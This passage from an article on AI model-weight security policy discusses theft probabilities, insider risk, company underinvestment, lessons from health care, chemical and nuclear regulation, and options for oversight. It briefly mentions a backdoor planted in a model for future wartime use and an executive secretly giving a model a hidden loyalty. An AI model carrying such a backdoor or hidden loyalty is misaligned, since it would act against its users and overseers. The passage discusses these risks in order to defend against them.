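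Tighter security may also hurt recruitment. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because free discussion can lead to breakthroughs. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to vet foreign employees or how much monitoring is feasible under state laws in California and Illinois.

### Whether partial security helps

Some rough numbers illustrate Braun's case for stopping weaker thieves even if the strongest states can still get in. Suppose 200 criminal groups and insiders each have a 1 per cent chance of stealing a model, and five states each have a 20 per cent chance. If their attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.99^200 × 0.8^5), or about 96 per cent. Security that stops everyone except the states lowers this only to about 67 per cent, but it keeps out the thieves most likely to sell or publish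 the model. It would also help against sabotage by keeping out many of the people reckless enough to risk a loss of control. The benefit shrinks if AI gives weaker attackers abilities that only states used to have.

Secrecy can make abuse by insiders easier. If only 30 people know what a model can do, and they all work for the same chief executive, few people could discover that the executive has given the model a secret loyalty. Confidentiality agreements may also discourage those few from telling anyone. Requiring two people to approve each important action protects against a lone employee, but does little to stop an executive who can choose both approvers.

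Under the draft SL5 standard, a company's own security chief or site manager would certify its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this would give meaningful assurance. The company could instead keep its weights secret while letting independent, vetted auditors inspect its access records and training data. This would slightly increase the number of people who might leak something, but the auditors wouldn't depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

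### Why companies may spend too little

Nevo argues that companies left to handle security themselves may not protect their models well enough, because they bear only part of the harm from an attack and any company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. The case for leaving security to companies is that they have money, technical expertise and strong commercial reasons to protect their models.

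Suppose better security costs a company 2 billion dollars and lowers the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company 10 billion, the security saves it 1 billion on average, so it isn't worth buying for the company alone. If the theft would also cost everyone else 90 billion, the total saving is 10 billion, five times the cost of the security. The gap between the company's losses and everyone else's may be wider for sabotage. Nevo points out that a backdoor planted for use in a future war doesn't affect a company's profits in peacetime.

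Competition adds to the problem. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries. Common rules could help, because a company that invests in security would fall less far behind its rivals if they had to do the same.

### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied seven sets of American security rules, including those for health care, chemicals and nuclear power. They found that such rules work poorly without independent checks, enough inspectors and regular updates.

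The health care rules, which protect patients' records, cover more than a million organisations. Regulators at first relied mainly on self-assessments. When they began to audit a sample of organisations, they found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent, to only 60 at one point, while incidents and complaints rose. Audits of military contractors in 2019 similarly found that firms vouching for their own security often lacked required protections such as multifactor login.

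The chemical rules set 18 security goals and let each site decide how to meet them. This made sense because a university laboratory and a large factory need different protection. But a 2020 review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for these sites in more than ten years. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce the rules. AI security rules could become outdated much faster.

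The nuclear regulator controls licences and requires plant operators to report performance figures and events that could threaten security. It then concentrates inspections on operators with serious or repeated problems. An AI regulator could do the same with reports of break-ins and suspicious changes to training data, but companies can't report tampering they haven't noticed, so the regulator would also need to run its own tests.

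A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect than the health care regulator, so it might manage with a small staff. But it would have trouble finding people who understand both advanced hacking and AI training, since the companies want to hire the same people.

Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches. A new law could set standards for every developer of high-risk models, backed by inspections, hacking tests run by the government, whistleblower protections and the power to suspend operations. This would provide the strongest security but impose the heaviest burden, and might help foreign competitors that face looser rules. The government could instead require good security only from companies that sell AI to it, or the industry could run its own certification scheme. The lightest approach is voluntary cooperation, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies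 vet staff.

The choice depends largely on how dangerous policymakers expect frontier AI to become. Mitch and colleagues had too little data to establish which kind of regime produces the best security in practice, and they interviewed few current employees of AI companies.

Regulation could also start small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first tell the government how they protect their weights and the integrity of training. The rules could become stricter as models become more capable, and audits of the largest data centres could come later. But at first the government would have only the companies' own accounts, the kind of evidence that proved unreliable in health care and defence.

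Nevo proposes testing those claims directly by having hackers from US intelligence agencies and the military attack important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the credentials of real insiders. Companies would have to fix any critical weaknesses quickly. To cover sabotage as well, the exercises would have to include attempts to alter a model or its training data, and a company would pass only if it detected them.
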